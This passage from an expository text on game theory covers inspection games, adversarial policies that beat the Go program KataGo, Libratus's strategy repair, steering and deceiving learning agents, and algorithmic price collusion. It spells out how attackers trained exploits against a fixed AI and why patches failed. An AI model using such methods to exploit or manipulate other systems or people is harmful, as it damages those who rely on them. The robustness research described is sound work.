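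To get −2 with precise announcements, he would have to visit each farm with probability 3/4, which would take one and a half visits a day. Collina and colleagues describe an airport that uses vagueness in the same way. It announces that it may check for any of several threats, then checks for only one each day. A leader who could commit separately to each follower would gain nothing more from ambiguity in zero-sum games. In general-sum games, however, a single vague commitment to all followers can do better than even the best separate ones.

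With an ambiguous commitment, someone has to choose from the announced set in a way that followers can't predict. Collina and colleagues propose a third party whom everyone trusts to stay within the set but whose method nobody knows. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) suggests subcontracting the choice or delegating it to an algorithm. If the farms learned that the third party flipped a fair coin, both would cheat and the inspector would get −4, the same as from his best precise announcement. If they learned that the third party always visited A, he would get −5, so the ambiguous announcement would be better for him on average only if they knew this in fewer than two thirds of rounds.

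The gain also disappears if the followers don't guard against the worst case. A farm that treats an unknown choice between two farms as an even chance expects 2 from cheating, so it cheats. Collina and colleagues cite experiments in which people facing ambiguity did guard against the worst case, but an attacker who is willing to risk capture may not do the same. The captain's announcement requires less of the attacker, who only has to know the rule and update his beliefs correctly.

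## Game-playing programs that opponents can study

A defender who hides a patrol or keeps her odds vague relies on the other side's ignorance. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can more safely use an exact equilibrium strategy, which earns just as much after the opponent has read it.

Such a strategy guarantees the value of the game, the highest average payoff that a player can secure against every possible reply. That includes the opponent's best reply, so publishing the strategy loses nothing as long as the opponent can't predict the individual random draws.

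A strategy designed to exploit a particular opponent has no such guarantee. Suppose the opponent plays Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always plays Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 per round. An opponent who reads this policy switches to Scissors and wins every round.

| Policy | Payoff while hidden | Payoff once read |
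|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Always Paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Even mix half the time, Paper otherwise | 0.125 | −0.5 |

If the opponent has read the policy in a share q of rounds, always playing Paper earns 0.25(1 − q) − q = 0.25 − 1.25q. The even mix earns 0, so always playing Paper is better only if q is below 1/5. Exploiting the opponent only half the time halves both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at 1/5.

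The opponent's habit could also be bait. The opponent loses 1 in total over four rounds of playing too much Rock against Paper, and wins it back in a single round of Scissors. So the trap is profitable if the opponent can play Scissors against Paper in more than one round out of five.

### Programs that only approximate equilibrium

A policy's exploitability is how much an opponent who best-responds to it can earn above the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, and always playing Paper has an exploitability of 1. Playing 34% Rock, 33% Paper and 33% Scissors has an exploitability of only 0.01.

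Exploitability is much harder to calculate in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both players see the whole board, so a perfect strategy exists that needs no randomization, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. David Wu, who created the leading open-source Go program, KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that even the 6-by-6 board has no rigorous solution.

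KataGo learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, a search looks ahead from the most promising moves, and the network then learns to imitate the results of the search. Idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, but real programs stop well short of that, and their success against people doesn't show how far short. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites two top programs for the board game Awari that experts had assumed were almost perfect. When researchers checked them against a database of perfect play, the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

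### How an attacker beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. KataGo's policy was fixed, and they had gray-box access to it, meaning they could give its network any position and see the output but couldn't read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

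The attacking program started with random weights and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against older versions of KataGo, then gradually moved it to stronger ones that searched more.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, which ended the game. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

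They trained a second attacker against the patched version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the original version of KataGo.

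| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo plays much better than any human when it searches 4,096 positions. More search makes the attack less effective, but it isn't a practical defense because searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

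The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker's win rate also puts a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and a coin flip decides who moves first, the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97.3% of games averages about 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability was at least that high, close to the 1 of a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws Paper.

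### People can repeat the attack

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, playing without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

People have also used the attack against other Go programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Without retraining, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Keeping a program's code private therefore offers limited protection if opponents can study a similar program.

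People do far worse against KataGo without the exploit. A weaker player who knew it could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win, but Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to win a close three-game match in July 2026. Those two stones were worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for each move after that (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He lost the first game badly, then won the second by simplifying the position early and protecting his lead. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that he also won the third.

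A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is consistent with the earlier games, but it wasn't a test.

### Defenses that stop only the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, even when the network searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

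Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defenses. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program.

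| Defense | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (December 2023 network) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, first new attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, second new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these attackers used a version of the ring attack. The first exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The attacker with the 81% win rate was trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, but its win rate fell to 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. The defenses made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Human experts could also carry out several of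 the new attacks.

Blocking a known attack takes relatively little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, and the final program beat all the earlier attackers. But it lost to new variants of the ring attack that people find no harder to defend against than the old ones. According to Wu, a person can grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas a network must be trained on many different combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and possible captures, and there are too many to cover.

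A newer design has been more successful against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues combined transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). In 720 games that started from positions with a ring, the original attacker beat the mixed network 24% of the time and a conventional network trained on the same human games 70% of the time. Ju, Wu and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, which is the test that Tseng and colleagues' defenses failed.

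KataGo switched to a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyze games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is evidence of better play in ordinary games, but not of resistance to an attacker. In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

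### How Libratus repaired its strategy during a match

The poker program Libratus faced opponents who were looking for its weaknesses, but it could change its strategy as they found them. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player zero-sum game in which each player has hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017, Libratus played four top professionals in Pittsburgh for 20 days, as Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed* describes. It beat them over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm called it the first AI to defeat top professionals at this game.

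Before the match, Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of poker with only some of the possible bet sizes. This gave it a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that was detailed in the early betting rounds and rougher later. In later rounds, or when the pot was large, it calculated a more precise strategy for the rest of the hand that accounted for the exact bet its opponent had just made. In early rounds with small pots, it relied on the blueprint, so opponents could look for bet sizes that the blueprint left out.

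Such a gap can make the program lose chips. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the blueprint covers a bet of 100 but not one of 150. The program's hand wins 35% of the time, and no further betting is possible. Calling a bet of 100 gains it 0.35 × 200 − 0.65 × 100 = 5 chips on average. If it treats a bet of 150 as a bet of 100, it still calls, but loses 0.65 × 150 − 0.35 × 250 = 10 chips on average. An opponent who notices this can keep betting 150 in similar situations.

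Libratus had a separate module to close such gaps. It examined the bet sizes that the professionals chose, identified likely weaknesses in the blueprint, computed strategies for the missing bets and added them to the blueprint. Libratus thus used information about its opponents' play to move closer to equilibrium. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sandholm contrasted this with the usual approach of finding and exploiting an opponent's mistakes, which leaves a program open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy.

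The repairs were private, but their value didn't depend on secrecy. A program that has learned the right response to a bet of 150 loses nothing if its opponent finds out, unlike a player who always throws Paper. But an opponent who could read the whole blueprint might have found the remaining gaps much faster. Libratus also varied its bet sizes from hand to hand, which made it harder to study.

The professionals could learn only from the hands they played, while the Go attackers trained for as long as they liked against a fixed copy of KataGo, so the match doesn't show that Libratus was more robust than KataGo. Still, the two Go papers suggest that methods from poker, which aim more directly at equilibrium, might lead to better defenses. Tseng and colleagues also propose programs that update themselves while an attacker is learning, much as Libratus did.

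### What the equilibrium default protects

An exact equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, but it doesn't win as much as possible from a weak opponent. It does better in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, where it averages 0 against everyone, because some poker players make bets and calls that lose money even against a strategy that isn't designed to exploit them.

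An approximate equilibrium guarantees as much as an exact one minus its exploitability, so publishing it compares less favorably with private play. Suppose the best available default in rock-paper-scissors loses 0.1 per round to an opponent who has read it. Against an opponent who favors Rock, secretly playing Paper then does better than publishing the default as long as the chance of being read is below 0.35/1.25, or 28%, compared with 20% for an exact equilibrium. In a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate the exploitability. A successful attack gives only a lower bound, and a failed attack doesn't show that the exploitability is small. People used KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, so an owner who plans to publish a program should first train attackers against it.

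The guarantee also requires a game between two players with opposite interests. In the inspection section's example, the player hiding from two searchers followed an equilibrium strategy, but announcing it doubled his chance of being caught.

A promise never to change a program can be a valuable commitment in general-sum games, but an owner who publishes an imperfect program for a two-player zero-sum game gains nothing from this promise, and attackers can search for weaknesses knowing that the program won't change.

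## Learning agents steered by an opponent who knows how they learn

KataGo's attackers could train for as long as they liked because the copy they faced never changed. An agent that keeps learning is harder to exploit this way. But its learning rule is also a policy, and an opponent who knows the rule can choose moves now to shape how the agent plays later.

### How to measure a learner's mistakes

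Suppose two players repeat a game for T rounds. In round t, the opponent plays aₜ, the learner plays bₜ, and the learner earns u(aₜ, bₜ). The learner's regret is the extra amount it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the opponent:

- regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the opponent does, so its expected regret per round approaches zero.

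*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee this. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every move and win every round, even though the learner would have won at least half the rounds by always playing whichever of heads or tails did better.

Multiplicative weights, a popular randomized rule, plays each action with probability proportional to (1 + r)^(S/h), where S is the total payoff the action would have earned so far, h is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and r is the learning rate. With k actions and r = √(ln k / T), its average regret over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.04 per round over 10,000 rounds.

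Multiplicative weights is a mean-based learner, so it rarely plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Formally, if an action's total payoff so far is more than γT below that of some other action, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

A learner can have no regret and still make the same mistake in half of all rounds. Swap regret measures such mistakes by allowing a separate replacement for each action:

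- swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here π is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action, such as playing Paper whenever the learner played Rock. A no-swap-regret learner guarantees that its expected swap regret also grows more slowly than T.

### Committing against a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an opponent who doesn't know how a no-regret learner learns can still earn almost its Stackelberg value per round by playing the same mixed strategy throughout. The result requires that the learner has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the learner's other actions always matches or beats it.

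The optimizer first shifts its best commitment slightly to break any tie among the learner's best responses in favor of the one the optimizer wants. Whenever the learner chooses a different response, it then earns less by some fixed margin, which adds to its regret. A no-regret learner can therefore choose other responses only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

In the inspection game, for example, if the inspector inspects at a rate of 0.11, cheating earns the firm 1 less than complying. Suppose the firm uses multiplicative weights and finds out after each round what both actions would have earned. Over a million rounds, its regret bound implies that it cheats in at most 17% of them. At an inspection rate of 0.15, cheating earns 5 less and the limit falls to about 3%. These are worst-case figures, but they show that how much less cheating earns affects how quickly a learning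 firm comes to comply.

If the inspector also adapts with a no-regret algorithm, he loses most of the benefit and earns far less than he would by inspecting at a fixed rate regardless of what the firm does. When two no-regret learners play each other and each has two actions, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The inspection game's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium, so the inspector's average payoff approaches −2.

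In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) prove that when two no-swap-regret learners play almost any game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one would gain substantially by switching to its best fixed commitment. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

### When steering earns more than commitment

An optimizer who knows that the learner is mean-based can sometimes do better than it could with any fixed commitment. Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the optimizer chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

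| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.01 stands for any small positive number. In the original, it shrinks as the game gets longer.

Suppose the optimizer commits to Top with probability p. The learner expects 1.01p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Mid and 0 from Right. If p is below 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the optimizer gets −2. If p is between 1/2 and about 0.99, the learner plays Right and the optimizer gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is higher, the learner plays Left and the optimizer gets 0. The best commitment therefore earns the optimizer 0.

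Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The simplest learner to analyze always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 506 | −1 | −494 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | |

In the first half, the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left soon loses its small lead. Mid is now the best response, but its poor record from the first half keeps it behind until the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 494 rounds. Over the whole game, the optimizer averages about 0.99 per round.

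The learner's total is about 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned it more, so it has almost no regret. But its swap regret is about 495, because Mid would have earned it 1 in every round where it played Right.

A learner that randomizes is slower to steer. Under multiplicative weights with the learning rate given above, Left's advantage of 0.01 per round changes the odds slowly. The learner therefore often plays Right during the first half, and the optimizer loses 2 each time. As a result, the optimizer averages only about 0.2 over 1,000 rounds and about 0.75 over a million.

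The schedule is a private policy, and it works only on a learner that doesn't know it. A follower that could read it would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Mid. The optimizer would get 0 in the first half and −2 in the second, for an average of −1. Commitment earns 0, and the schedule earns about 1 if the follower hasn't read it, so the schedule is better on average only if the follower has less than a 1/2 chance of reading it.

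That threshold assumes that the optimizer can't revise its schedule. Suppose instead that it returns to Top for good once the follower has played Mid ten times in the second half. A follower that has read this rule too will play Mid ten times and then go back to Left, so the optimizer loses 20 over the whole game, or 0.02 per round. With this safeguard, the schedule is better than commitment against the simple learner unless the chance of being read is above about 98%. The safeguard requires a safe action that the optimizer can always return to, which not every game provides.

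Brown and colleagues give a linear program that computes the most an optimizer could earn against any no-regret learner, including one designed to be exploited. In this game the limit is about 1.005, so the simple schedule nearly reaches it. In some other games, the optimizer earns much less than the limit against mean-based learners because they almost never play dominated actions.

### Learners that resist steering

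In constant-sum games, where the two payoffs add up to the same number, steering brings no lasting gain. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as it would by playing the best single reply to the optimizer's average mix every round, so the optimizer gets little more than the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an optimizer who knows that its opponent uses multiplicative weights, but can't see the random draws, can average at most about 0.04 per round over 10,000 rounds. The owner of a no-regret learner therefore risks little by publishing the learning rule in these games.

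Deng and colleagues prove that in general-sum games, an optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the learner plays Right, Right must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average mix over those rounds, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimizer could have committed to that mix and received the same response, so it can't have averaged much more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner plays Left or Mid.

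A learner with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. In hindsight, it could have played the first action every time, played the second every time, or swapped the two throughout. Its regret for not swapping them is the sum of its regrets for the other two changes, so it must also be small. This is why the example needed a learner with a third action.

Hartline describes how a no-swap-regret learner would play that game. The learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it plays Right. All of those rounds come after the optimizer switches to Bottom, so Mid looks better than Right from the start. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the optimizer gets −2.

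One way to build such a learner is to run a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. Each algorithm proposes a probability distribution over all the actions. The learner chooses its own distribution, p, so that drawing an algorithm according to p and then an action from that algorithm's proposal gives each action the same probability as p does. It reports the payoffs of all actions to each algorithm, scaled by the probability that p assigns to that algorithm's action. With k actions, the learner's swap regret is at most k times the regret of a single algorithm.

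This protection may take a long time to work. In another of Hartline's games, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the follower answers Left, the follower earns 0.01 if it answers Up with Right, and all other payoffs are 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, because the follower prefers Right. But a follower whose average swap regret is still 0.005 could be playing Left half the time, which would earn the leader 0.5. Hartline also notes that games with private information and games with several moves in sequence require stronger guarantees than no swap regret.

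### What the optimizer has to know and compute

The optimizer has to know the learner's payoffs to find its best commitment. If it doesn't, it can try to infer them from the learner's replies, but a mean-based learner may take a very long time to reveal them.

Brown and colleagues construct games in which the learner has safe actions that do fairly well against several of the optimizer's moves. A mean-based learner keeps playing these until a single move dominates the optimizer's entire history, then plays its best response to that move. The optimizer therefore has to lengthen the history by a constant factor for each new move it tests. If the history had to double each time, twenty tests would take about a million rounds.

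In these games, the optimizer can approach its Stackelberg value against any no-swap-regret learner within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the optimizer's number of actions. Committing to a strategy can therefore be easier against a learner that is harder to steer. Brown and colleagues also show that an optimizer can learn quickly from opponents that keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds, because older rounds influence those opponents less.

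An optimizer who knows the game and the learning rule still has to find a good schedule of moves, which Deng and colleagues describe as a control problem. The running totals of the learner's actions form a state, and each of the optimizer's moves pushes that state toward a region where a particular action has the highest total. They left open how to find the best path.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that this is hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can always find a schedule whose total payoff is within cT of the best, for some constant c above zero, so the shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The result covers every mean-based learner whose odds depend deterministically on the history, provided γ is small enough. It holds even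 if the optimizer may mix its actions but is compared only with schedules that don't. Angelos Assos, Yuval Dagan and Nived Rajaraman had earlier proved such a gap for multiplicative weights and unmixed schedules.

The proof takes a known hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no direct links between them, and turns it into a game. The optimizer first has to "activate" a point by playing one action many times, and can then "harvest" it for payoff by playing another. If it activates two linked points, the learner is drawn to an alarm action that pays the optimizer nothing. A schedule that earns a lot would therefore reveal a large set of unlinked points.

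A mean-based learner shouldn't rely on this result for protection. The hard games have many actions, and the number grows with the length of the game, while in the three-column game the opponent needs only a simple schedule. The proof also depends on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make planning easier.

In zero-sum games, the optimizer can simply best-respond each round to the learner's current mixed strategy, without considering later rounds. It then earns at least the value of the game every round, and its total falls short of the best schedule's by no more than the learner's regret.

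### Followers who mislead a learning leader

Leaders learn too, and many methods for finding the best commitment work by estimating the follower's payoffs from his replies. A follower who knows this can reply as if he had different payoffs.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher strikes one of them. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B. The two types are equally likely, and only the poacher knows his type.

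| | Defender, patrolled | Defender, unpatrolled | Type A, patrolled | Type A, unpatrolled | Type B, patrolled | Type B, unpatrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Area 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| **Area 2** | 0.99 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |

If the defender knew she faced type A, she would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. He would then expect 0 from striking either area, and she would earn 1/2 if he broke the tie in her favor by striking area 1. Against type B, she would split her time evenly and earn 0. An honest poacher would soon reveal his type. For instance, if she spends 60% of her time in area 1, type A prefers to strike area 1 and type B prefers area 2. She would therefore average 1/4 against honest poachers.

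But type A can gain by imitating type B. If he strikes wherever type B would, she concludes that he is type B and splits her time evenly. He then strikes area 1 and averages 1 instead of 0, while she gets 0 against both types. Discovery alone doesn't deter him, because if she sees through the pretense, she returns to patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time and he gets 0, the same as if he had been honest.

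She can deter him by committing in advance to how she will use what she learns. If the poacher acts like type A, she still patrols area 1 three quarters of the time. If he acts like type B, she patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B prefers area 2. This lowers her payoff against type B from 0 to about −0.005. But a type A who pretends to be type B now has to strike area 2, where he expects −1/3, so he prefers to be honest. She averages almost 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best single patrol plan for both types.

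The remedy assumes that the poacher must keep acting like type B after she settles on a patrol. If he could switch to area 1 unnoticed, his payoff would still be almost 1. Gan and colleagues also prove that when there are many possible types, even a rough approximation of the leader's best policy is hard to compute. For a fixed number of types, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower who can imitate any payoffs, rather than only those on a short list of types, can always compute nearly optimal fake payoffs in polynomial time. One of their examples amounts to a bargain over a prize worth 1. The leader commits to a probability of keeping the prize, and the follower either accepts or takes an outside option, which leaves the leader with nothing. The outside option is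 worth 0.1 to him, so she can keep the prize 90% of the time and he will still accept. But if he behaves as though it were worth 0.9, she learns to keep the prize only 10% of the time, and his payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

A deceptive follower can't reduce the leader's payoff below her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does. In zero-sum games this equals her Stackelberg value, so deception can't hurt her. In the patrol game her maximin payoff is −0.0025, so type A's imitation lowers her payoff almost as far as any deception could.

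A follower's deception can even help the leader, as Gan and colleagues illustrate with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both lose 2. If the follower instead acts as though joint cooperation were worth 0.01 to him, the leader can get him to cooperate by cooperating about 99% of the time, and each of them loses only about 1. But if he acts as though it were worth 1, she needs to cooperate only half the time, and he loses 2, the same as if he had been honest.

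### What a leader can still learn

Dynamic pricing shows how deception can make learning useless. Suppose a seller thinks a regular customer is equally likely to value an item at 10 or at 4. If the seller charges 10 at first and drops the price to 4 after a refusal, a patient customer who values the item at 10 will refuse once and then pay 4 every time. No such scheme does better than charging 10 in every round, which earns an average of 5 per round.

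Albert, Dawkins and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. They prove that in games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a committed leader can gain by learning approaches one as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower is patient and fully strategic. The leader's best dynamic policy also does at least as well as asking the follower to state his type and then using the same strategy every round. Computing that policy is hard in general, but in simulations, leaders who learned in the first few rounds and then exploited what they learned came close to it.

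The result depends on the leader's ability to commit. Without it, she faces what economists call the ratchet effect, in which a worker produces less than he could because he expects good results to bring a higher quota. The result also requires that she know how likely each type is and care about her average payoff. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work, which found that a static policy was best for leaders who prepare for the worst possible distribution of types.

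How much a leader loses also depends on how far the follower can depart from his best response. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who sets an incentive based on her estimate of the follower's private type. She announces the incentive formula and her learning rule, and observes his actions with noise. He secretly chooses how to distort his actions, subject to a limit C on the expected total of his squared distortions, with each round's distortion weighted by a constant.

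Over T rounds, the learner's loss compared with knowing her opponent's type grows in proportion to log T or C, the limit on his total distortion, whichever is larger, but never faster than T. Her average loss per round therefore approaches zero if C grows like the square root of T, but not if C allows a fixed amount of distortion per round. No learning rule in the class studied avoids this, because if she could distinguish two similar types very accurately, one of them would gain by imitating the other. She can match this rate without knowing C by averaging all past observations, after correcting each for the estimate she was using at the time. The analysis covers only games with quadratic costs and a type that is a single number.

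When the leader uses a poor learning rule, some manipulation by the follower can help her. In one example, she uses only the latest observation, and her estimate of his type averages 46.2% of the true value. The follower wants her to believe that his type is three times its true value. With a very small budget, he can raise her average estimate to 47.6%, which reduces her loss. With a budget about thirty times as large, he distorts his actions so much that she loses more than she would without manipulation.

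## Sellers who commit to a pricing algorithm

The learners in the previous section needed protection from opponents who knew their rule, but a seller in a market may profit from openly committing to a rule that keeps adapting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a rival who responds to such a rule in its own interest can raise prices far above the competitive level, which benefits both sellers.

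### The pricing game

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and set their prices simultaneously in each of many rounds. One unit sells per round. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split it. Production costs nothing, and prices are whole dollars from $1 to $10. The buyer will pay at most $10, so a monopolist would charge that price.

If both sellers charge the same price of $3 or more, either can earn more by undercutting the other. In any Nash equilibrium of a single round, prices are therefore at most $2 and each seller earns at most $1. Economists call these prices competitive.

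In the repeated game, the first seller (the learner) deploys a no-regret algorithm. The second (the optimizer) then chooses its own rule, knowing how the learner adapts. By the theorem, if the optimizer earns at least as much as it would by picking a price uniformly at random each round, both sellers average at least a fixed fraction of the monopolist's revenue. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the price steps, while the competitive price approaches zero as the steps get smaller. The result holds for every no-regret algorithm, and a version of it holds when the higher-priced seller keeps some of its customers.

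### Why the learner's price goes up

Suppose the optimizer does pick among the ten prices at random and never reacts to what the learner does. Because the odds are fixed, a no-regret learner again plays a best response in nearly all rounds. Its best price is $5. On average, the learner then earns $2.75, the optimizer earns $1.25, and the buyer pays $4. Charging $1 would almost always make the sale but earn the learner very little.

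The optimizer can do better with a deliberately chosen mix of prices. For example, it could charge $10 in 40% of rounds, $7, $6 and $5 in 10% each, and $4 in the remaining 30%.

| Learner's price | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner's average profit** | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 2.00 |

The learner settles on a price of $9. It sells only when the optimizer charges $10, but it earns more this way than by competing for the other sales. The optimizer makes those sales at $4 to $7 and earns 3.00 on average. The buyer pays $6.60 on average, up from at most $2, and the sellers share the whole increase.

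This may take a long time. A learner could charge a price other than $9 in up to 14% of a million rounds, according to the regret bound given earlier for multiplicative weights.

The general proof uses the random mix. With prices measured as fractions of the monopoly price, the learner can earn at least one fifth against random pricing by charging one half. Charging less than one fifth is therefore never its best choice, so the optimizer can make sales by pricing below that. The learner's share follows from its no-regret guarantee. If the optimizer earns c per round on average, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 by charging c/2 throughout, so a no-regret learner earns at least about that much.

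This proof guarantees the optimizer only about 1% of monopoly revenue and the learner about 0.001%, which hardly justifies the paper's phrase "near monopoly". Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found much higher revenues when they computed the optimizer's best fixed mix for up to 200 price levels. Each seller earns close to 1/e, or 37%, of monopoly revenue, so the average price is about 74% of the monopoly price.

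A short calculation with continuous prices explains the 1/e. If the learner's best response is to charge just under the monopoly price of 1 and earn c, the optimizer can charge more than any lower price p with probability at most c/p. Otherwise, the learner would earn more by charging p. The optimizer does best when this probability is exactly c/p for every p from c up to 1, which leaves probability c on the monopoly price. Its revenue is then c ln(1/c), which is highest at c = 1/e, where both sellers earn 1/e.

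In this game, unlike the three-column game in the previous section, the optimizer could earn no more by steering the learner with a secret schedule of changing prices than by committing to a fixed mix that the learner could read in advance. A no-regret learner always earns at least p times the share of rounds in which its rival charges more than p, and the buyer never pays more than the optimizer's own price. These facts limit the optimizer's earnings to c ln(1/c) whatever it does.

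### Is this collusion?

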